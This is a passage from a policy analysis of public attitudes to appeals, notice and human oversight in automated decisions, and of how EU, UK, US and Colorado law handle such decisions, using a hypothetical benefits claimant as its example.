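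Offering an appeal has a more positive effect when researchers ask about fairness. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an invented case in which a bank's algorithm denies Kim a loan. The researchers varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim could contest the result.

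Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other features left unexplained. The chance to contest the decision made people rate the procedure as much fairer, and accounted for 14 per cent of the equivalent variation. People's overall verdict was much more closely related to how fair they found the procedure than to how fair they found the information.

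The kind of appeal mattered little. In one version, Kim could object and send new information, but the same system would decide again. In another, a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision from the original information. Both raised the ratings by similar amounts, although people judged the human reviewer more ethical. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports that rejected borrowers in a 2022 experiment by Lyons and others also cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. These results complicate the demand for a human reviewer. Ruth, for example, might prefer a machine that would read her missing bank statement to a person who could look only at the old file.

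Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. In each of eight rounds, 1,919 American job seekers chose which of two hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and which safeguards they offered.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
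|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

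These job seekers valued an appeal more than half as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. They valued it about equally whether the system's error rate was 10 or 30 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points. If people wanted an appeal mainly as a way to correct errors, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate.

They conclude that applicants may value an appeal partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect, but they acknowledge other possibilities. Applicants might trust an appeal less when the system behind it makes more mistakes, which could cancel out their greater need for it. Real appeals also take time and effort, which the safeguards in the experiment did not require.

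An appeal mattered to American job seekers but hardly at all to people in the UK judging benefit decisions. The studies differed in their questions as well as their settings, which may explain the gap. Job seekers often saw a system with an appeal beside one without it, which makes the appeal easy to notice and to want. Each participant in the UK study read about the appeal either in every round or in none. The job seekers also had to pick one of two AI systems and could not reject both, so an appeal could decide their choice without making them any keener on either system.

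### Notice, oversight and disclosure

Notice made a large difference in Waldman and Martin's experiment on decisions by public bodies. They recruited 294 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 30 short descriptions of decisions made by a computer program and rated their legitimacy from −100 to 100. The decisions ranged from which potholes to mend to which services a patient would get under Medicare or Medicaid, the American public health programmes. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

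Computer decisions received an average rating of −26 when the public body neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, −4 when it notified them, and 9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Human decisions averaged −9. Respondents also read what share of the decisions were wrong, and each 10-percentage-point increase in that share lowered the rating by about 11. Notice therefore raised the rating about as much as a 21-percentage-point drop in mistakes would.

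That figure probably overstates the effect of notice. The descriptions without notice stated that the organisation "does not notify citizens", which sounds like an admission of secrecy, whereas Ruth's text message just didn't mention the model. The experiment shows that people object to an agency that openly declines to tell them, but not how they would react to a letter that does not mention the model.

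For the health services, oversight scored about 13 points above notice, while for potholes the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, a companion study by the same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, found that oversight scored about 6 points below notice alone for company decisions, including hiring and insurance claims. The difference disappeared when respondents also learned how the decision had turned out. People may trust an overseer who works for a public body more than one who works for a company, though neither study tests this.

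Human oversight had no apparent effect in the scenario about Kim's bank either. Yurrita and colleagues found their data about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect on the fairness of the procedure than if it had one. In their scenario, an employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence was low. The job seekers, who valued human involvement so highly, were choosing systems in which a human made the decision. People seem to care whether the human decides or only supervises, so an agency that promises "human oversight" may be offering the version they value less.

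Telling people that AI is involved might lower their trust, but the evidence is indirect. Respondents in Waldman and Martin's study knew that a computer was making the decision, so their ratings can't show what happens when someone who assumed an official was in charge learns otherwise. The nearest evidence is the UK round in which AI and officials performed equally well. People slightly preferred the officials, so the mere fact that AI is deciding seems to count against it a little. Dong and colleagues found that the more people disliked an AI program, the more they expected its use to reduce their trust in the government.

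An honest notice might therefore reduce trust in an agency at first. Silence can avoid that loss only until people find out. A better experiment would send two groups the same suspension letter, but include the sentence "A computer model helped to select your claim" only in the first group's copy. The second group would learn about the model from a newspaper a month later. Comparing the two groups' trust in the agency after that would show whether silence had preserved more trust than notice.

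### Does a good outcome matter more than a fair procedure?

People care about procedure, but they care more about whether the person affected gets a good outcome. In the study of company decisions, when the description mentioned no safeguards, decisions with good outcomes averaged 33 on the legitimacy scale and those with bad outcomes averaged −4. Adding an appeal to a review board raised the average for bad outcomes to 18, still below the 33 for good outcomes without an appeal. It barely changed the average for good outcomes, which was 36 with an appeal.

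The rise from −4 to 18 overstates the effect of the appeal, because the two figures come from separate surveys with different respondents. Within a single survey, an appeal scored 8 points above plain notice, while a bad outcome lowered the score by 27 points. Similarly, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on five styles of explanation in which the outcome influenced people's sense of fairness more than the style did.

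But outcomes mattered less when the decision was important. For advertisements and music recommendations, a good result scored about 60 points higher than a bad one. For hiring and insurance claims, which are closer to benefits, the gap was about 27 points. Respondents were already uneasy about letting a program make those decisions, and a favourable result reassured them less.

Some decisions remained unacceptable to respondents even with an appeal. When respondents learned that a program had partly used someone's race, even good outcomes averaged −34, and an appeal raised that by only about 10 points. An appeal gives a person another chance at a better result, but it doesn't justify using an improper reason. This could matter for Ruth if her objection is that the agency should never have counted her house moves against her.

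An appeal mainly affects how people see unfavourable decisions, so an agency would learn little about its appeals from a general satisfaction survey. Most of the answers might come from people who got their money without needing to appeal. The agency would learn more by surveying people whose claims it had refused or suspended.

### Why a popular safeguard may not win people over

The 65 per cent of people in the UK survey who said that appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI may have been wrong about their own reactions. They may also see an appeal as a minimum requirement, not as a reason to accept the system. A tenant would refuse a flat with no lock on the front door, but a lock won't persuade her to take a flat she dislikes.

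Kim's case fits this explanation. Participants rated how much voice Kim had in the process on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could challenge the initial decision, and −0.65 when a new person would review it. The appeals raised the ratings, but people still thought Kim had too little say. When the researchers invited comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the case already included some.

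People would give similar answers, though, if they doubted that the appeal would work. Asked whether Kim could influence the outcome, participants gave average scores of −1.21 and −1.30 for the two kinds of appeal, only slightly higher than the −1.69 for no appeal. Such doubt would also help to explain why people want human reviewers. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that people who like to be in control of their lives had a stronger preference for human review. They suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm.

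How an agency should respond depends on which explanation is right. If people treat an appeal as a minimum, the agency has to deal with whatever else they dislike about the system, such as its mistakes or its use of irrelevant facts. If they doubt the appeal, the agency could make it easier to use and publish how often reviewers change a decision. Yurrita and other colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about what they would need to contest a public algorithm. They wanted help understanding and challenging the decision, and they wanted to know who was responsible. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling one group that officials overturn 2 per cent of the decisions people appeal, and another group that they overturn 40 per cent. If the second group were no more willing to let AI decide, doubt about the appeal would be a poor explanation.

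A widely used system may still lack people's consent. Among the job seekers, 7.8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. They could look for an employer that doesn't, but Ruth can't take her claim to another benefits agency, so we can't tell from her continued claims whether she accepts the model that scored her.

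## What do European and British laws guarantee?

European and British data-protection laws give people their strongest rights when a computer makes an important decision with no real human involvement. People can often have a human reconsider such a decision. Most of these rights do not apply if an official took a meaningful part, although people can still ask to see their own data. The European Union's AI Act will extend notice to many decisions that officials make with an AI system's help, but the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027.

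### When Article 22 applies

France's 1978 data-protection law stopped courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing, as Rijo recounts. The EU turned this idea into a general right in 1995 and later included it in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 covers a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. If Ruth's agency were in an EU country, suspending her payment would plainly be a decision with a legal effect, because it changes what she can claim from the state. Any dispute would be about whether the caseworker's involvement means the decision was not based solely on automated processing.

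In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 still covers a decision if the official simply approves every score. If Ruth's caseworker read only the score and the summary, and suspended nearly everyone in his queue, the agency would struggle to argue that his involvement was meaningful. If he opened her uploads, looked for the bank statement and considered ringing her, Article 22 would not apply to the suspension, even if he reached the wrong answer.

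No person took part in selecting Ruth's claim, but being chosen for a check is not in itself a serious loss. If the agency automatically stops payments while flagged claims wait in the queue, the score alone deprives Ruth of money, and Article 22 probably covers it. If payments continue until a caseworker acts, the agency can argue that the score only put her claim in the queue.

The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, not merely as a right that people have to invoke. Under this reading, the agency needs a lawful exception before it starts automating decisions. If the law only let someone in Ruth's position object, the agency could automate first and wait for complaints, and a claimant who had never heard of the score would not know to complain.

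Rijo links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. But the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine its public authorities, so fines may deter a benefits agency less than they deter a company.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-reference company, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had worked out the score, the company told her the score and the broad method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information to the lenders, who made the decisions.

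In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because the lender could not explain a score it had not produced, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The same reasoning applies to a landlord who relies heavily on a credit score.

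Ruth's case differs in that one agency both produces the score and acts on it, and she has no contract with that agency. The principle still seems to apply, because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome. Suppose caseworkers receive 1,000 claims with scores above 80. The score has practically determined the outcome if they suspend 950 of them, but not if they read the files and suspend 200. A high suspension rate would not prove that the score was decisive, since caseworkers might have checked every file and agreed with the model. But it would be better evidence than anything in Ruth's own file, and only the agency has that figure.

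Claimants can also challenge such systems without relying on Article 22. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the SyRI fraud-scoring system on human-rights grounds, without deciding whether Article 22 applied.

### Exceptions for contracts, consent and public bodies

An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

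A benefits agency can rarely rely on a contract or consent. Ruth has no contract with the state, and her consent would not be free if refusing it left her without money. Public bodies therefore usually rely on the legislation exception, under which the GDPR requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The contract and consent exceptions give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

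EU law gives people a right to a human reviewer when a bank's algorithm refuses them a loan, but if a benefits agency's algorithm suspends a payment, the claimant gets whatever safeguards the national parliament considered suitable. The claimant seems to need the stronger protection, since a borrower can try another bank. The GDPR's preamble recommends human intervention and an explanation for all such decisions, but a preamble is not binding by itself.

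National rules vary. Section 31a of Book X of Germany's Social Code lets a benefits authority issue a fully automated decision if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must still consider any relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated process would miss. That rule would help Ruth if the software had overlooked her bank statement and she knew to point it out.

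French law requires more notice. When a public authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, the decision letter must say so. The person can then ask how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, and what weight it gave to each factor. These duties also apply when an official made the final decision. If the decision was fully automated and the letter omits the statement, the decision is void. French authorities also may not decide an administrative appeal by computer alone, which comes close to the human appeal that survey respondents ask for. Disclosure is not required where it would hamper the prevention of offences, and an agency looking for fraud would probably try to use this exception in Ruth's case.

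### What people can find out

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require organisations to disclose that they make solely automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, in which case it normally has up to a month to inform them. Article 15 applies when people ask for their data, which they can do at any time.

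Ruth would normally get the Article 13 information from a privacy notice when she applied. Articles 13 and 14 don't clearly oblige the agency to write to her on the morning of the suspension to tell her that a model had picked her claim. According to Rijo, most people discover such decisions through the right of access under Article 15, which only helps those who think to ask.

Article 15 is also useful when a caseworker was properly involved in the decision. Ruth can ask for a copy of the personal data the agency holds about her, which should include the score of 83 and the generated summary. She might notice that the summary left out her bank statement. The agency has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex, by which time she could owe several months' rent. National laws may also limit access to protect investigations.

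In an Austrian case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice decided how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know why, and the company that ran the check claimed its method was a trade secret.

The court ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the judges suggested that an organisation could tell people how different data would have changed the result.

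For Ruth, such an explanation might read: "Without the new bank account, your score would have been 76 and we would not have reviewed your claim." She could check whether the agency had recorded the account correctly, and decide whether a new account was a fair reason to single her out. A dishonest claimant could use the same explanation to learn which facts to hide, so an agency would probably resist giving it.

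A company that withholds information as a trade secret must now show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information, as Rijo reports. The ruling should make it harder for a public body to refuse an explanation by citing its software supplier's trade secrets. But the right to an explanation of the logic still applies only if the decision was solely automated. If the agency proves that Ruth's caseworker weighed her case, she is entitled to her data but not to an explanation of how the model turned it into 83.

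### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them, mostly regardless of how much the caseworker did. Under Article 26(11), an organisation must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help staff make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output has seriously harmed their interests. The organisation must then describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both rights still apply when an official has signed the decision letter.

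Both articles apply to uses listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, and to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not name software that ranks would-be tenants for a private landlord, though it would cover a credit score used within that software.

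Most AI that reads medical scans is high-risk under separate rules for medical devices, and Article 26(11) does not cover those systems. Yet Pew's American respondents most often wanted to be told about AI when it was used for scans and diagnosis. A patient in the EU might therefore be told when AI is used to assess whether she is entitled to treatment, but not when it detects a tumour.

The model that scored Ruth may not be covered either. Her agency could argue that the model only chooses which files to open and that the caseworker decides eligibility. She could answer that the score led directly to the loss of her payment, so it helped the agency to withdraw a benefit. Her argument seems stronger where suspension usually follows selection, but the wording allows both readings.

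The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an agency running a scheme like Australia's Robodebt would owe no notice under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing, including such software, but a simple calculation that an official properly checks can fall outside both laws.

Article 86 doesn't entitle people to a new decision. Ruth could learn that the score played a large part in her suspension and still have to rely on another law to get the money back.

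These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU then moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Businesses had worried about the lack of technical standards and guidance. That is a reasonable ground for delaying rules on testing and design, but a weak one for delaying Article 26(11), because an agency can add a sentence to a letter without technical standards.

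If Ruth lost her payment in December 2026, she could not yet rely on Article 26(11). It is less clear whether she could rely on Article 86, because it is in a separate chapter on remedies. If the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, she could argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026. The agency would reply that this right depends on which systems count as high-risk, and that the rules for deciding this are not yet in force. Some claimants could wait much longer than December 2027, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

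### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would change Article 22 in two ways. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision.

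EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

The rewording alone would change less than this suggests, because the same three exceptions would remain and anything outside them would still be unlawful. It might matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The change to the contract exception is more serious. A customer can now argue that an insurer did not need to automate a decision because its staff could have made it, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

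The proposal then went to the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. Their first draft, in February 2026, omitted the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that restores part of the change by easing the contract test in a recital (a numbered paragraph in a law's preamble), while keeping the prohibition. The June draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also includes a recital under which an organisation may automate a decision that a human could make.

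Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article, so this is a softer change than the Commission wanted. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports reform but criticizes the Council for trimming the law itself while lengthening its recitals. It argues that this gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

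Governments were due to settle their position in June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to the trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. They reached agreement on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists the main changes, on matters such as cookies, research and sensitive data, and does not mention automated decisions. The June draft shows how governments were approaching Article 22, but they had four more months to revise it.

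The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), in the German outlet Netzpolitik, gives February 2027 as the expected date. Parliament, Council and Commission will then negotiate a common text. Until the new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as it stands.

Easing the contract exception would have little effect on Ruth, because her agency relies on legislation. It would matter more to a tenant screened by a landlord's software, or to someone applying for private health insurance.

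The proposed changes to the right of access pose a greater risk to claimants. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right for purposes other than protecting data. Ruth wants her file to get her money back, which an unhelpful agency might have treated as such an abuse. The Council's October version would require the organisation to demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law firm's example is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from a claimant with no income should be safe under that test.

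Governments also want to exempt organisations from the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, such as when a craftsman deals with a client. In the June draft, the Council of the EU excluded dealings with public authorities and solely automated decisions from this exemption, so Ruth's agency could not have used it.

### Britain's new rules

Britain has already loosened its rules more than the Commission proposed. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by computer alone without fitting them into one of three exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

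Article 22A requires anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision to consider how far the decision depended on profiling. This counts in Ruth's favour because the caseworker received her file as a result of profiling, which gave him a reason to doubt her before he opened it.

Ruth's caseworker meets the ICO's criteria for authority and timing, because he had the power to let the payment continue and acted before it stopped. He may not meet the criterion for data, depending on what he opened in seven and a half minutes. Two claimants in the same queue could have different rights because he read one file carefully and skimmed the other. An agency could avoid this uncertainty by giving every flagged claimant the full safeguards.

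Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, which would include the medical evidence in a disability benefit claim. The DWP would need either the claimant's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis for the decision. These conditions are an obstacle for many companies but a smaller one for the DWP, because the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions on behalf of officials.

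Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply whatever the organisation's legal reason for automating. Britain is therefore less strict than the EU about when a body may automate, but it gives benefit claimants stronger minimum protections afterwards. Claimants in the EU have to rely on national law for these protections.

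This changes less for British claimants than for customers of private companies. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, people already had a right to written notice and a fresh decision when legislation authorised the automation. Private companies, however, no longer have to show that automation was necessary for a contract.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could expand or reduce claimants' rights without a new Act of Parliament. They could rule that an official who sees only a score and a summary is not meaningfully involved, which would bring many more claimants under the safeguards. Or they could decide that a brief check is enough.

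Another British rule might prevent Ruth from learning her score. Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018 covers risk-scoring systems that government departments use to detect unlawful claims for public money. A department need not disclose how such a system has classified a person, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively. This exemption applies to the information duties in Articles 13 to 15 but not to the safeguards in Article 22C, so the department must still inform Ruth about the decision if the caseworker only followed the score. If he took a proper part in the decision, she has no right to that notice, and the department may be able to withhold the score when she asks for her data.

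### The gap between these laws and public opinion

The Pew and Rutgers questions about disclosure covered decisions with or without meaningful human involvement. The law is narrower in scope, which makes a large difference to Ruth.

| Law | If the caseworker only followed the score | If the caseworker weighed the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | General notice, and an explanation if she asks. Human review depends on national law. | A copy of her data if she asks. |
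| AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice, and an explanation if she asks, provided the Act covers models that select claims. | The same. |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Notice of the decision, a chance to respond and human review. | None of these, though she can ask for her data. |

There is a case for drawing the line where the GDPR and British law do. If an official has really thought about her claim, Ruth already has the human judgement most people want. Officials also use software for almost everything, so a broader rule could put notices on every letter, and claimants might stop reading the notices.

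That argument works better for human review than for notice. Ruth can't claim that her caseworker merely followed a score unless she knows there was one. If a rule requires notice only when human involvement was inadequate, the agency first has to judge its own staff, and the claimant may never learn there was anything to dispute. Many people in the UK survey worried that welfare officers would rely too heavily on AI, and under this rule it is largely up to the agency to find out whether they do.

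French law avoids the problem by treating notice and human appeal separately. An authority must give notice whenever it bases a decision on an algorithm, and it must have a person decide any administrative appeal. The AI Act takes a similar approach to notice, but not to appeals.

The shortfall in human appeals is smaller than these data-protection rules suggest, because ordinary social-security law often provides an appeal whether a person or a machine made the decision. If a British agency ruled against her, Ruth might win at a tribunal by producing the missing bank statement, but still not learn that a model had selected her claim and could select it again the following year.

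## What do laws in the United States, Australia and other countries guarantee?

American welfare recipients have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before a state cuts off their payments, whether or not a computer was involved. Newer American laws on automated decisions give claimants less extra protection than their wording suggests. Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the state's Department of Law considers that it does not bind state or local government. California's rules, which will cover existing systems from the same day, apply only to businesses. Canada's federal government has set stricter rules for its own departments. Australia will soon require a brief disclosure in privacy policies.

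### A hearing before the money stops

In the 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare on a caseworker's recommendation and offer a full hearing only afterwards. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come before the benefits stopped. Otherwise, someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited, and would have to look for food and rent money when she should be preparing her case.

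The court required the state to give recipients notice, with detailed reasons, before stopping their payments. Recipients must be able to speak in person, present evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. The official who decides must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons.

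None of this depends on how the agency reached its decision. The Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, and the court treated welfare as more like property than charity. An American in Ruth's position therefore wouldn't have to prove that her caseworker merely followed the score, though she might have to under Article 22 of the GDPR.

If Ruth's benefit were American welfare, the agency would have to tell her about the missing bank statement before it stopped her payment, and she could bring the statement to the hearing. A score of 83 is not evidence that she broke a rule, so it should not be enough to cut her off. But the ruling doesn't clearly oblige the agency to mention the model, so she could win without hearing about it, as she could at a British tribunal.

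The right to a hearing beforehand is also limited. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. A claimant who could show that a model often flags the wrong people would have a stronger argument for an earlier hearing. These protections apply only to governments, so a tenant cannot use them against a private landlord.

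### When a score counts in Colorado

Colorado's new law applies to many private decisions that the Constitution does not cover. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that had never taken effect. The new law drops the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to complete annual impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Those duties would have made companies look for problems in a system before anyone complained. The remaining protections rely more on people the system has turned down to read a notice and make a request.

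Colorado's law applies when a system's output materially influences a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone, but it doesn't have to be the only basis for the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company can't avoid the law merely by having a person review every output. This is the main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR.

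The size of that difference depends on what counts as trivial. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law requested comments on two definitions in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, a factor would be trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", however much other factors mattered. Under the second, an output could be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role.

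Suppose a letting manager in Denver reads an applicant's references and payslips, looks at a software score, and refuses her mainly because of a bad reference. The first definition would probably cover the decision, since the score had some influence. Under the second, the landlord could argue that the reference mattered far more. The department chose the second for its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That creates some of the same difficulty as Article 22, because an applicant's rights would again depend on how much work the manager did, which she could not see.

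Under the draft, however, the company must prove what the manager did. The draft presumes that a score or recommendation about the person influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched it. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists evidence that could rebut this presumption, such as the manager's independent analysis of the original documents. Staff instructions that treat the score as authoritative would count against the company.

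### Are Colorado's public agencies bound?

The Act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and "essential government services and public benefits", a list that seems to include the decisions Ruth's agency makes. But the duties fall on a "deployer", which the Act defines as a person doing business in Colorado. Mondaq reports that the Department of Law, in a letter accompanying the October draft, said the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The department encouraged them to comply voluntarily.

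The Act's wording gives some support to the opposite view. It has no clause exempting governments, and it lets schools meet their duties through "any applicable district complaint or appeal process", a phrase that would have little use if the law didn't cover public school districts. A court could therefore disagree with the department. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and his own department disclaims them, so in practice a claimant shouldn't expect to rely on them.

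Some private bodies that give out assistance are still covered. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, uses the example of an organisation that gives home buyers grants towards closing costs. The duties of a company that runs a model for a benefits agency are less clear. The department asked for comments on whether to confirm that a supplier has no duties when its customer is exempt.

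Health care and insurance have exceptions. Most of the Act's duties do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which include most hospitals and health plans. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus fuller information when a system helps decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt, which probably covers much of the software that reads scans. Insurers covered by the state's separate insurance statute count as already complying. The Act has more effect on housing than on benefits or health.

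### From refusal to review

If Ruth applies for that Denver flat, the landlord can give the pre-use notice through a link on the application page. If the landlord refuses her after using her score, it must also send her an adverse-decision notice.

The August draft would have made this notice unusually informative. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because software has rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the risk score and the data used to produce it, in this case her rental history and credit score. The landlord could not give "internal standards" as the reason. If information was missing, the notice would have to state what was needed, which could have saved Ruth's benefit when her bank statement went astray.

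Accounts of the October draft differ on whether it still requires the principal reasons for a decision. Mondaq reports that the department removed the separate duty to give them but left the phrase in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists principal reasons among the required contents, along with any score or inference and the data behind it. The difference matters to applicants because someone who learns only that software produced a score has much less to contest than someone who learns that the score was based on an eviction that never happened.

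After the notice, Ruth could ask for her data and have factual errors corrected. Under the August draft, her word that a record is wrong would be enough if the landlord got the record from somebody else and has no document to support it. She could also ask for human review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or someone who works under them. The reviewer would need suitable training and freedom from pressure by senior managers, and would have to give reasons that address her evidence instead of repeating the system's general logic.

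A human review may reconsider the evidence or only check the software's result. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's examples, software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of rule violations, but earlier investigations had cleared her of some of them. Checking that the software worked wouldn't resolve the dispute, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence. In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked and that the credit score was too low. That review wouldn't address a customer's objection that the cut-off itself was unfair.

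The landlord must offer review only where this is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review (2026) raised the question of whether an employer with thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every one. Under the draft rules, whether a review is reasonable depends on its cost relative to the harm to the person, and on whether that harm can be undone. The rules presume that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, which the August examples say includes the loss of a home. A company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must produce specific evidence. The adopted rules keep this duty, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

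Delay is a bigger problem for someone looking for a home. The landlord can take thirty days to send the notice, and the October draft would allow another forty-five for a review, so Ruth could wait seventy-five days even if she replied on the day the notice arrived. The August draft would have required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That could keep a tenant in her home while someone reconsiders her lease, but it would do little for an applicant, because the landlord will usually have let the flat to somebody else.

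### What businesses object to

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the draft would presume a system influenced a decision even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion. This would happen more often with more accurate systems. Crenshaw also thinks the rule removes a reason to pay for careful reviewers, since their work would no longer exempt a company from the law.

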